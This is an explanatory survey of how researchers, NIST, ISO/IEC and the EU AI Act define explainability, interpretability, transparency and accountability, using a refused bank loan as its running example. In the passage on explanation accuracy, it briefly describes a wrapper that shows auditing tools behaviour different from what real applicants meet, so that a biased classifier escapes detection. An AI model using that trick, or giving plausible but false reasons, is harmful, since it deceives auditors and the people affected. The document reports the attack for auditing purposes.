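# Explainability of AI systems: how standards, roadmaps and laws define it, and how it relates to interpretability, transparency and accountability

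## Explainability and the three terms it is confused with

Explainability is the extent to which people can get reasons they understand for the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI system is the whole product, including its software and documentation, that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. As these systems spread into lending, hiring, medicine and welfare, regulators and standards bodies began to ask for explainability, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) developed to provide it. The term has never had a settled meaning. Many writers use transparency and interpretability as synonyms for it, and accountability often appears alongside it.

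A refused loan shows how the four terms differ. Suppose a bank's AI system scores an application below the bank's threshold, and the bank turns the applicant down. Transparency concerns what the bank has disclosed about the system, including whether it uses one at all, what data goes in and who tested it. The system is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from an application to a score, and explainable if somebody can give this applicant reasons for this refusal in terms the applicant understands. Accountability concerns who must justify the refusal to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is a relation between people and institutions that no feature of the software can create alone.

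The answers can differ for the same loan. A bank could publish every number in its scoring software even if nobody could follow how it works. It could use ten simple rules but keep them secret. It could give the applicant a clear list of reasons but no one to complain to, or compensate people for wrong refusals without finding out why they happened.

The model is the part of the system that computes the score. Programmers can write a model by hand, but most are now learned, which means an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit past examples. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and its parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections. People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reason about what happens between them. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the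 Mind of the Beholder*, repeat a distinction between models that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret and models that are too complex for any human to comprehend. Disclosing the model removes only the first cause. They add that complexity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking.

Developers can deal with complexity by building a self-interpretable model, which is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short list of rules. Or they can build whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of the refused application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights show which inputs mattered most for applications like this one. This is a local explanation because it covers one output and its near neighbours,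 whereas a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan as its example of a local explanation and suggests that a global one suits someone looking for bias across all applicants.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build self-interpretable models when much is at stake, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The case for doing so depends heavily on whether simpler models are less accurate. Many engineers assume they are, but Sokol and Flach think it is wrong to treat simplicity and accuracy as inherently incompatible. In credit scoring, at least, a simple model has remained in use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites a technical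 report in which the American scoring company FICO describes training its credit models by logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of factors such as debt ratio and late payments, and gives interpretability as a reason.

### From printed rules to unreadable parameters

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, stored its knowledge as rules taken from experts. One rule was, roughly, that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Explanation started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed in the programming language LISP the rule the program was using. The team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify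 the program's questions to a physician, and they had a translation working by 1973. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

Both commands relied on the program's record of its goals and the rules it had tried for each. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and shows the rule that needs a fourth. A second WHY moves up to the next goal and shows that the category helps to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the grounds for a fact. When the physician asks how the program established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier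 answer.

Explanations of this kind were accurate almost by construction, since the program displayed the rule it was using. But the program contained nothing about why the conclusion followed from the premises. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes this gap as most harmful in teaching, where the user does not already know the rules. The team also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew, so the difficulty of fitting explanations to their audience predates the difficulty of explaining neural networks. The link to accountability is also old. The same chapter reasons that physicians must understand a program's advice before they act on it, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do.

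Learned models changed the problem. In a short history for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Mihály Héder points out that the owners of these models can examine every detail of them, which makes "black box" a strange name. He prefers the term "epistemic opacity" for people's lack of understanding. A bank could print out its network's parameters just as MYCIN printed its rules, but the printout, though complete and correct, wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

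### How researchers divide up the words

Lipton noticed that papers on machine learning kept claiming interpretability for their models without defining it, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Lipton sorts them under two headings. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it has three levels:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, as a loan clerk with a pocket calculator might.
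- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as the weight that a late payment carries.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution; for deep neural networks they had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

The other category, post-hoc explanation, covers additional information people can get from the model, such as a sentence, a picture, a local approximation or a list of similar past cases.

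No family of models is inherently interpretable, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age or immune deficiency, so a person who reads that weight may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

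Lipton is even warier of post-hoc explanations, because a developer who optimises them to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but false. Lipton compares this to admissions officers who attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" and so disguised racial or gender discrimination. A bank's refusal letter could mislead in the same way, even if nobody intended to deceive.

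Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms the person can understand. They started from a dictionary entry for "interpret", so their definition of interpretability includes the word "explain". They argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, which means that people cannot write down everything they want from the model. A lender may want a fair model but have no full formula for fairness, so someone has to check the model's reasons. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. They see no need for explanation where errors have minor consequences, or where long use has shown that a system works, as with sorting mail by postal code.

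They also propose ways to test whether an explanation works, so that "understandable" can be judged by how well people perform a task. An experimenter can show people an explanation and a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. Or the experimenter can include the output and ask what would have to change to get a different one.

Other writers distinguish these terms differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the terms by the question each one answers and uses transparency only for questions about the people and institutions behind a system. Sokol and Flach hold that transparency and explainability both overcome opaqueness, but that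 only explainability leads to understanding, because a person has to use background knowledge to reason about what the transparent model reveals.

| Source | Interpretability | Transparency | Explanation or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | The umbrella term | A person understands how the model works | Post-hoc explanation, one branch of interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms | No separate definition | No formal definition |
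| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | How far a model makes sense to an observer | The model is understandable by itself | Actions a model takes to clarify its inner functions |
| Mittelstadt | How the model functions, or how it produced an output | How people designed, tested and govern the system | Statements about the model's functioning or behaviour |
| Sokol and Flach | Close to explainability, their preferred term | Insight into the model | Reasoning about such insight that produces understanding |

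The transparency column is the most worrying because its definitions can lead to opposite judgments. A bank that runs a large neural network but publishes its test reports and names the officer in charge does well by Mittelstadt's meaning and badly by Lipton's. The reverse is true of a bank that secretly runs ten simple rules. If an official orders banks to be "transparent" without defining the word, it is unclear which of the two is in breach.

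Specialists also confuse these terms. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms that researchers often use interchangeably, and say that the list is incomplete. Rudin and colleagues, in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and admit that even they find the literature very difficult to follow.

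A book chapter on AI in schools contains two examples of this confusion. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, credited Doshi-Velez and Kim with a definition of explainability that was actually a definition of interpretability. Their diagram of Lipton's scheme also put explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability beneath it, whereas Lipton puts interpretability at the top, with transparency and post-hoc explanations beneath. Both errors appear in a paragraph that cites Lipton on the misunderstandings that loose use of such terms can cause. After publication, the authors added two footnotes to the preprint correcting the errors, which they attributed to oversight.

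The corrected chapter is now consistent, but it can still mislead a reader. Kieser and colleagues use "interpretability" mainly for post-hoc explanations, whereas Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that need none, and most wants to keep the two apart. A bank that orders an "interpretable" scoring system could receive either a model with post-hoc explanations or one that needs none, depending on which of these works its supplier has read.

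### A definition with blanks to fill in

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, wanted a definition that software engineers could turn into requirements. They reviewed 229 papers, found that the definitions varied considerably, and discussed the candidates in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. They define a system S as explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A, in a context C, if and only if there is an explainer E who, by giving information I, enables A to understand X in C. On this definition, the claim that a system is explainable is incomplete until someone specifies the aspect, the addressee and the context.

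The first choice is what counts as the system S, and even this affects what must be explained about the loan. If S is only the model, nobody has to explain the threshold that the bank set, although that threshold may be why the application was rejected.

In the literature, the aspect X can be the system in general, its reasoning processes, its inner logic, the model's internals, its intention, its behaviour, its decision, its performance, or its knowledge about the user or the world. The applicant cares about the decision. An engineer looking for a fault may want the parameters, and an auditor may want the relation between inputs and outputs across thousands of cases. Success in explaining one aspect is little evidence of success with the others.

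The addressee A can belong to any of five groups, taken from earlier work by Langer and colleagues: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In a loan decision, the loan officer is a user and the applicant, who may never touch the software, is an affected party. Herrera's *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with an example from medicine, where a designer, a doctor and a patient will each mean something different by understanding the system.

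The context C consists of a person, a system, a task and an environment, and it changes under time pressure or high stakes. The same applicant may need a two-sentence explanation at the counter and several pages a month later, when preparing a complaint. In the paper's discussion, the explainer E is the system or part of it, but the word in the definition is "entity", which could also include a loan officer or an outside expert.

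The definition has a weakness in its remaining element, the information I, which it does not require to be true. One can reply that the word "understand" already requires truth, because nobody really understands a refusal through a false account of it. But Chazette and colleagues favour that word partly because researchers can measure understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. A questionnaire will identify a confused applicant, but not one who confidently believes the wrong reason, unless whoever marks the answers already knows the right one.

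A catalogue by the same authors lists 57 software qualities that explainability may affect. It treats transparency and accountability as separate qualities that explanations support. It also lists trade secrets as something explainability can harm, which is one reason a bank may resist explaining its systems.

### The August 2026 comparison

In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) tried to merge this line of work into one terminology fit for a standard. They compared four formal definitions, including Chazette's, but acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically. They found that the definitions disagree mainly on how much an explanation must achieve. Köhl and colleagues required it to make any representative of the target group understand the matter, while Chazette's later doctoral thesis asks only that it contribute to understanding. Leue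 and colleagues side with the thesis because explaining usually takes several exchanges. They also add a goal that the explanation should serve, such as the customer's trust.

Their own change is to allow the system that explains to be different from the system that needs explaining. In their example, a smart coffee machine ignores an order, and a phone app later tells the customer that the machine was being cleaned. They call a system that explains itself "self-explainable". The change makes sense for lending, because the software that drafts the refusal letter is often separate from the model that produced the score.

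It also gives "post-hoc" a second meaning. Leue and colleagues use the term for an explanation that comes after the event it explains, while Lipton uses it for a kind of explanation drawn from a model that has already been trained. For example, a letter that quotes the one simple rule behind yesterday's refusal is post-hoc in Leue and colleagues' sense, but it belongs under transparency in Lipton's scheme.

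The boldest proposal is to make truth part of the definition, which in its final form calls an explanation "provably correct information" that measurably contributes to understanding. This closes the gap in the 2021 definition. It requires developers to deduce explanations from provably correct models of the system, meaning engineering descriptions such as architecture diagrams and communication protocols. According to the paper, this is achievable for systems, though it concedes that models of the surrounding context are harder. But a diagram of a neural network shows how its units connect, not why a particular applicant scored low. Taken strictly, the definition would exclude most present-day explanations of neural networks. The paper also says that correctness is not necessary for something to be an explanation, only that false explanations are undesirable. That sounds more like a case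 for making correctness a separate requirement, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in its four principles. The paper's evidence is two invented traffic scenarios, and it reports no test with users.

### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

Definitions like these matter more once official documents adopt them, and those documents differ a good deal in force. A standard is a voluntary text that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts by consensus. A company that claims to conform must meet every requirement in it, which ISO marks with the word "shall", but nobody has to make the claim unless a customer writes the standard into a contract or a law refers to it. ISO publishes a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A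 specification may also contain requirements and is equally voluntary.

A standardization roadmap surveys existing standards, sets working definitions and lists the standards still to be written. It is not binding, but it has influence through the committees that later work from its list and sometimes adopt its vocabulary.

A law binds the people it names whether or not they agree, and courts decide what its words mean. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also gives certain standards, called harmonised standards, a role between voluntary and compulsory. A European standards body writes them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means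 that it complies. Héder expected a draft on transparency from the engineers' association IEEE to become a harmonised standard. IEEE is not one of the European standards bodies, so one of them would first have to adopt the text.

The arrangement leaves much of the defining to the standards committees. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke, Bennek and Winkler, who found the AI Act's provisions on explainability too abstract to yield specific metrics. The refused applicant has no claim against the bank for ignoring a roadmap, or a standard it never promised to follow, but can go to court if the bank has withheld an explanation that a statute guarantees. The judge will then have to decide what counts as an explanation.

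## NIST's four principles of explainable AI

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) is a non-binding report from NIST, the measurement institute of the US Department of Commerce. NIST released a draft for public comment in August 2020 (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) and the final report thirteen months later. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues offer the principles as groundwork for measuring explanations. They apply them only to systems that someone wants or needs to make explainable, and accept that some systems may need no explanation.

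NIST first defines three terms. An output is the outcome of a task or an action the system takes. The process is the design, procedures and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about its data. An explanation is any evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or a process. In NIST's example of a loan application, the output is the decision to approve or deny, not the score, so the bank's threshold also needs explaining. The definition by Chazette and colleagues left open whether it does.

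The four principles are:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the people who are supposed to receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation Accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process works.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

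Under the Explanation principle, a system must provide an explanation to count as explainable, but the explanation need not be correct, informative or intelligible. A letter that reads "we refused your application under our lending policy" probably satisfies this principle. The Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy principles set standards for the explanation itself. A clear but false letter satisfies Meaningful but not Explanation Accuracy, and the reverse is true of a printout of the model's parameters.

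Knowledge Limits fits this scheme less well. NIST's diagram presents it as another property of explanations, but its wording concerns when the system should refrain from answering. For example, a letter can explain clearly and accurately how the model scored an applicant whom it should never have scored. Phillips and colleagues say the principles are strongest when a system follows all four, but they give no rule for weighing a failure on one against success on the others.

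### What each principle asks for

The Explanation principle is deliberately broad. A system may merely "contain" its evidence, so a short list of lending rules qualifies even if the bank never writes to the applicant. Boggs (2020), commenting for the defence contractor Leidos, called the principle rather weak because it amounts to a yes-or-no attribute, and suggested replacing it with something like completeness. NIST kept the principle but gave it no measure of its own. In the chapter on evaluation, Phillips and colleagues refer back to their survey of explanation methods.

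SHAP, one method in that survey, uses an idea from game theory. It treats the applicant's details as players in a team and the model's score as the team's payoff, then credits each detail with its average effect on the score over every order in which the details could be added. Suppose a typical applicant scores 700. Replacing only the typical debt with this applicant's debt gives 660, replacing only the late payments gives 680, and replacing both gives 620. Debt lowers the score by 40 points if it is added first and by 60 if it is added second, so its share is 50. The late payments get 30, and the shares add up to the full drop of 80.

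A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller monthly debt payment. Developers usually look for the smallest such change. Boggs objected that the smallest change is not always informative, since altering a single pixel can sometimes flip an image classifier's answer, which shows that the model is fragile but explains little else. Either method would satisfy the Explanation principle, as would a letter giving a false reason, because the principle doesn't require explanations to be accurate.

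An explanation is meaningful only if its intended recipient understands it. What counts as meaningful varies with the person's knowledge and purpose, and changes as people gain experience with a system. NIST classes regressions as self-interpretable, but Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, questioned whether a regression with thousands of variables would be meaningful. Lipton had raised a similar doubt about long rule lists.

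Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how well people understand an explanation. Some ask people to predict the model's output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, and count how often they are right. Others check whether explanations help with a task. Lai and Tan, whose work NIST cites, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and compared their accuracy with and without explanations from a machine. Researchers also use rating scales, but these, like questionnaires, can't show that a clear explanation is false. NIST sets no pass mark for any of these tests. ITI (2020), a trade association of large technology companies, asked how testers should sample the audience and what to do when its members disagree, but NIST's final report answers neither question.

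The Explanation Accuracy principle adds the requirement that explanations be true. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was right. A system can have either one without the other. A bank may correctly refuse a loan to someone who would have defaulted, but send a letter that gives a false reason. Or its model may wrongly refuse a good customer because its data include a loan she has already repaid, and the letter may accurately report that reason. The second letter is more useful because she can see the mistake and challenge it. Haga and Vickers worried that an explanation that closely matches a bad model makes people overconfident in the model, and they wanted NIST to link the two kinds of accuracy more closely.

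Most tests of explanation accuracy change something and measure the effect. Samek and colleagues deleted the pixels that an explanation marked as important, a few at a time, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. If the score hardly changes, the explanation probably identified the wrong pixels. But the score may also fall just because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues therefore removed the pixels and retrained the model before measuring it again. A bank could run the simpler test, without retraining, on its refusal letters by changing the debt figure given as the reason for refusal and checking whether the score changes.

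Such tests can miss deliberate deception. Slack and colleagues built a wrapper around a biased classifier to fool explainers that rely on slightly altered copies of an application. The wrapper lets the biased classifier decide real cases but gives different answers on the artificial copies, so the explainer describes behavior that real applicants never encounter. Phillips and colleagues report this attack themselves. It suggests that an auditor who can only query a bank's system from outside should be cautious about declaring its explanations accurate.

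The Knowledge Limits principle covers two situations, which NIST illustrates with a program that identifies birds. If someone uploads a picture of an apple, the input is outside the program's domain, and the program should answer that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program's confidence falls below its threshold, and it should say that the image quality is too low. Boggs thought the blurry bird showed a limit of information rather than knowledge. His example of a knowledge limit was a sharp picture of a species the program had never learned. That case seems the most dangerous of the three, because neither the subject nor the picture quality indicates a problem.

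NIST has no measure for this principle either. Phillips and colleagues found so little work on evaluating knowledge limits that they left the subject out of their evaluation chapter. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) suggested mentioning calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. NIST did not include the suggestion in the final text. Calibration would help with the confidence threshold, but a model well calibrated on ordinary applicants can still be badly wrong about unusual ones, so testers would need to check the domain separately. The principle also doesn't specify who decides about the loan when the system gives no answer.

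### When accuracy and meaning conflict

A full explanation of how a system reached its output may be too detailed for most people to use, but a short one that everybody understands will leave things out. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and her parents. They also discuss a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it, so it might score poorly on accuracy, but people need a brief message when they have to find shelter.

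Google (2020) used GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as an example. An explanation that correctly reflected how all the parameters interacted would be incomprehensible, and would take too much computation to produce for every output. Google concluded that meaningful explanations will often have to simplify or use analogies, which a literal reading of the draft might not allow. NIST responded in the final report that the principle "allows for flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics".

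That flexibility is reasonable for omissions but risky for errors. The tornado alert leaves out the radar data but contains nothing false. A refusal letter that gives the two most important of ten factors is also incomplete but not false. A letter that cites a factor the model did not use is wrong, even if it is easy to read, and a bank should not be able to defend it as a simplification. NIST uses "accuracy" for both completeness and truth, which makes it harder to distinguish omissions from errors. The report also quotes a stricter standard from Adrian Weller, who wants explanations to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details".

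How often the conflict arises also depends on the model. Where a short rule list predicts as well as a neural network, which Rudin says is often possible, the bank can give the applicant the actual rule. NIST also considers a system more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation, so the bank could send the applicant a two-sentence letter and keep a detailed record for the auditor. Someone would need to check that the letter and the record agree.

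### What changed after the public comments

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists 54 submissions, including ones from Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and Cynthia Rudin. NIST also held a workshop with 42 breakout sessions in January 2021. Phillips and colleagues thank the commenters and panelists but don't link specific changes to specific comments. Several changes match what commenters had asked for, based on a comparison with the draft wording reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020).

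| | August 2020 draft | September 2021 final |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for "all outputs" | Reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation Accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process |
| Knowledge Limits | Designed conditions "or" sufficient confidence | Designed conditions "and" sufficient confidence |
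| Definition of output | The result of a query | An outcome, or an action the system takes |

The change from "all outputs" to "outputs and/or processes" matters most to a refused applicant. Google had objected to the original wording, arguing that it may be impossible to explain fully how a deep neural network produced a specific output, and that a general account of the system can sometimes serve people better. It recommended model cards, short documents that describe a model's design, limitations and appropriate uses. The Future of Life Institute (2020) likewise asked for information about where training data came from. The final wording accommodates both requests, but its "and/or" means that a bank could satisfy the Explanation principle by publishing a model card and giving no reason for any individual refusal. Google itself thought that systems reviewing loan applications might need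 explanations that follow the principles more literally, but NIST did not include that distinction in the principles.

Several commenters couldn't tell whom the draft meant by "users". ITI complained that it used "humans", "users" and "consumers" interchangeably. Microsoft (2020) asked whether a user was the person making a determination with the system or the person it affected. Montgomery and Rossi (2020), in *IBM Response to Draft NISTIR 8312*, proposed dividing people into providers, owners and users, and defined users as those who use the system directly. That definition would have excluded a loan applicant assessed by a bank's system. The final report's term, "intended consumer(s)", can include the applicant, but it also lets the bank decide whom it intends. The change was incomplete, since the final report's abstract still says "individual users".

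NIST's draft had also counted an explanation as meaningful if a user could understand it "and/or" it was useful for completing a task. Haga and Vickers quoted that sentence and recommended renaming the Meaningful principle after user understanding. NIST kept the name but dropped usefulness from the test. This makes the principle simpler, although an applicant could understand a letter and still not know what to do next.

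NIST's draft of the Knowledge Limits principle allowed a system to operate either in cases it was designed for or when it was sufficiently confident. The final version replaced "or" with "and", so a system must now meet both conditions. A model trained on salaried employees might be highly confident about a farmer with seasonal income, and the draft would have allowed it to decide that case. Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Institute for Defense Analyses did not ask for this correction in their comments, and NIST's own staff may have noticed the error.

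The definition of output changed in the direction Boggs had requested. He pointed out that self-driving cars and robots act without anyone submitting a query, and Haga and Vickers raised the same problem. Google and ITI objected to what they saw as an assumption that every AI system must be explainable, and the final report states that it does not assume this. Montgomery and Rossi complained that the draft never mentioned how risky an application was. The final version has a section on risk, but it mostly covers the risks that explanations create, such as exposing trade secrets. IBM had wanted to know how much explanation a loan decision needs compared with something less serious, and the section doesn't answer that.

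NIST rejected some proposals for larger changes. Microsoft wanted the whole report to be about transparency, with explainability, traceability and communication as components. ITI thought "principles" sounded too final and preferred "attributes". Datta and colleagues asked that explanations of individual decisions capture causal influence by separating the inputs that drive a model's prediction from inputs merely associated with those inputs. The final principles call for the "reason" behind an output and do not mention causes.

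### Human explanations as a baseline

Loan officers, doctors and judges also have to justify their decisions, so Phillips and colleagues asked how well people meet the same four principles. They considered only people's explanations of their own judgments. Some readers of the draft wanted the chapter on this comparison removed, but NIST kept it. Haga and Vickers saw no reason why humans would make a useful benchmark, and IEEE's US policy committee recommended rewriting or removing the chapter (IEEE, 2020).

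People can explain their judgments, but doing so may interfere with the judgment itself. Expertise also tends to become automatic, which makes it harder for experts to put their reasoning into words. In lie detection, one of the report's examples, people do poorly when they have to say outright whether someone is lying. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put their average accuracy at 54%, slightly better than chance. Some experiments get better results from indirect categorization tasks, in which participants don't have to say whether someone is lying.

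Phillips and colleagues judged whether human explanations are meaningful by asking whether listeners reach the conclusion the speaker intended and whether they agree with one another on what that conclusion is. Their main example is forensic scientists giving evidence to juries. Jackson and colleagues had studied how well jurors understand such evidence and found that most types of explanation were misleading or prone to confusion.

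The results on explanation accuracy are worse. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues ran a supermarket tasting stall where shoppers sampled two jams and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the jars, gave the shoppers another taste of their supposed favourite and asked why they had picked it. Shoppers noticed the switch in no more than a third of the trials, including similar ones with tea. In the rest, they justified a choice they had not made. In a later experiment on this effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, the same group altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and many participants argued for the reverse of what they had originally marked.

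Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence that neural markers of a decision can appear up to ten seconds before a person is aware of deciding. In that experiment, people chose freely between two buttons, which is very different from a credit officer reading a file.

People do somewhat better on the knowledge limits principle. People, including experts, generally misjudge their ability relative to others. But they can often tell when they have made an error, even without feedback, and their confidence in a particular answer predicts its correctness better than chance. An eyewitness's confidence is informative if the interview hasn't contaminated the memory and not too much time has passed.

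The report concludes that people have only a limited ability to meet the principles. In its news release on the draft, NIST asked whether humans measure up and answered more bluntly that "we don't". The IEEE committee raised a serious objection to this conclusion, saying that the chapter drew almost entirely on evidence of failure and ignored research in law and expert decision-making showing that people can explain their decisions accurately in certain contexts and when they follow certain practices. Unlike a shopper surprised at a jam stall, a loan officer who fills in a form while working through an application has notes against which her explanation can be checked.

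Montgomery and Rossi argued that people using AI should not necessarily face a higher standard than people working alone. But a bank can test its model by rerunning it on the same application with one figure changed, as often as it likes, and nobody can test a loan officer's memory that way. It therefore seems fair to expect more accurate explanations of the model's decisions than of the loan officer's.

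### How, why and what in the 2023 framework

The four principles do not separate explainability from interpretability. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which NIST published in April 2021 as NISTIR 8367, David Broniatowski, who also co-wrote the four principles report, had already argued that they are distinct requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve it. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values.

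Broniatowski's argument draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store both the exact details of what they read and its gist, and tend to rely on the gist when they make decisions. An applicant may forget that her debt ratio was 43% but remember that she owes too much for her income. People also differ in how much detail they want and how easily they can extract meaning from it, so he concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different types of users.

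NIST made a similar distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations released in January 2023. The framework has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it lists "Accountable and Transparent" separately from "Explainable and Interpretable" (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*). In the framework, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. Interpretability refers to the meaning of the system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do. Transparency is how much information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it.

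The framework also matches each term to a question. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means for the user. In the example of the refused loan, a transparent bank discloses that software scored the application and that the score fell below the threshold. An engineer can explain how the model combined the inputs. The applicant learns why she was refused if someone tells her that she owes too much for her income to make repayment likely.

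This distinction doesn't match the 2021 report, where a reason for a refusal was an explanation. In the 2023 framework's terms, the same reason looks more like interpretation, because it tells the applicant why and not how. A supplier who promises a bank "explainability" in the 2023 sense could deliver a technical description that no applicant would understand, although the framework does recommend tailoring descriptions to people's roles and knowledge. How and why also overlap in ordinary English, since "The model gave heavy weight to your debts" could answer either question.

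None of the three questions is about who must justify the refusal. The framework pairs transparency with accountability because it treats the first as a precondition of the second. An applicant needs to know that software was involved before she can complain about it. But readers could take the pairing to mean that accountability consists mostly of disclosure.

NIST's explainability research page, *AI Research* (NIST, 2020), lists the September 2021 report as the final version of the four principles. The page was last changed in March 2026 and now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it. Etemad's July 2026 adaptation for Canada still builds on version 1.0 of the risk framework.

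NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposes preliminary text for a template-based standard on documenting datasets and models. The templates would specify the fields on which there is broad consensus and leave most of the detailed guidance on filling them in to later work. Such documents could satisfy the "processes" half of the Explanation principle, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her would still need an explanation of the output.

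## The ISO/IEC and IEEE definitions

ISO and its sister organization for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines terms such as "explainability" for later ISO/IEC documents but doesn't require AI systems to be explainable. ISO/IEC (2022) published the vocabulary in July 2022. The European edition, ISO/IEC (2023), has the same text, and national standards bodies across Europe had until December 2023 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

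### The 2022 vocabulary

Under ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people understand. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online table of definitions from SC 42's documents, reprints the entry with its note. According to the note, explainability should answer "Why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action.

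Read literally, this wording requires the system itself to express the reasons. If a bank's model returns only a score and a loan officer works out the reasons afterwards, the system is not explainable. The definition by Chazette and colleagues would accept the loan officer's explanation, because their explainer can be any entity. The bank could meet the literal requirement by adding explanation software and counting it as part of the system.

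The definition does not specify which factors are important. Suppose an applicant loses 50 points for debt, 30 for late payments and 5 for a recent change of address. The bank could leave out the address, and perhaps the late payments too, and still claim to have expressed important factors. The word "influencing" is stricter, because a factor that the model did not use cannot have influenced the result. A letter that cites such a factor does not meet the definition, although it would satisfy NIST's Explanation principle.

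The definition also refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. A log that only the bank's engineers can read would arguably qualify.

The note about "Why?" separates explaining a refusal from defending it, much as NIST separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. But the note conflicts with NIST's 2023 framework, in which explainability concerns "how" and interpretability concerns "why". A bank that asks suppliers for explainability therefore needs to specify which document's definition it means.

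ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for systems and organizations. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources, is available to the relevant stakeholders. An organization is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions in a "comprehensive, accessible and understandable manner". Only the definition for organizations requires the communication to be understandable, so a bank could meet the definition for systems with a technical file that few people can follow. Both entries include a warning that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality.

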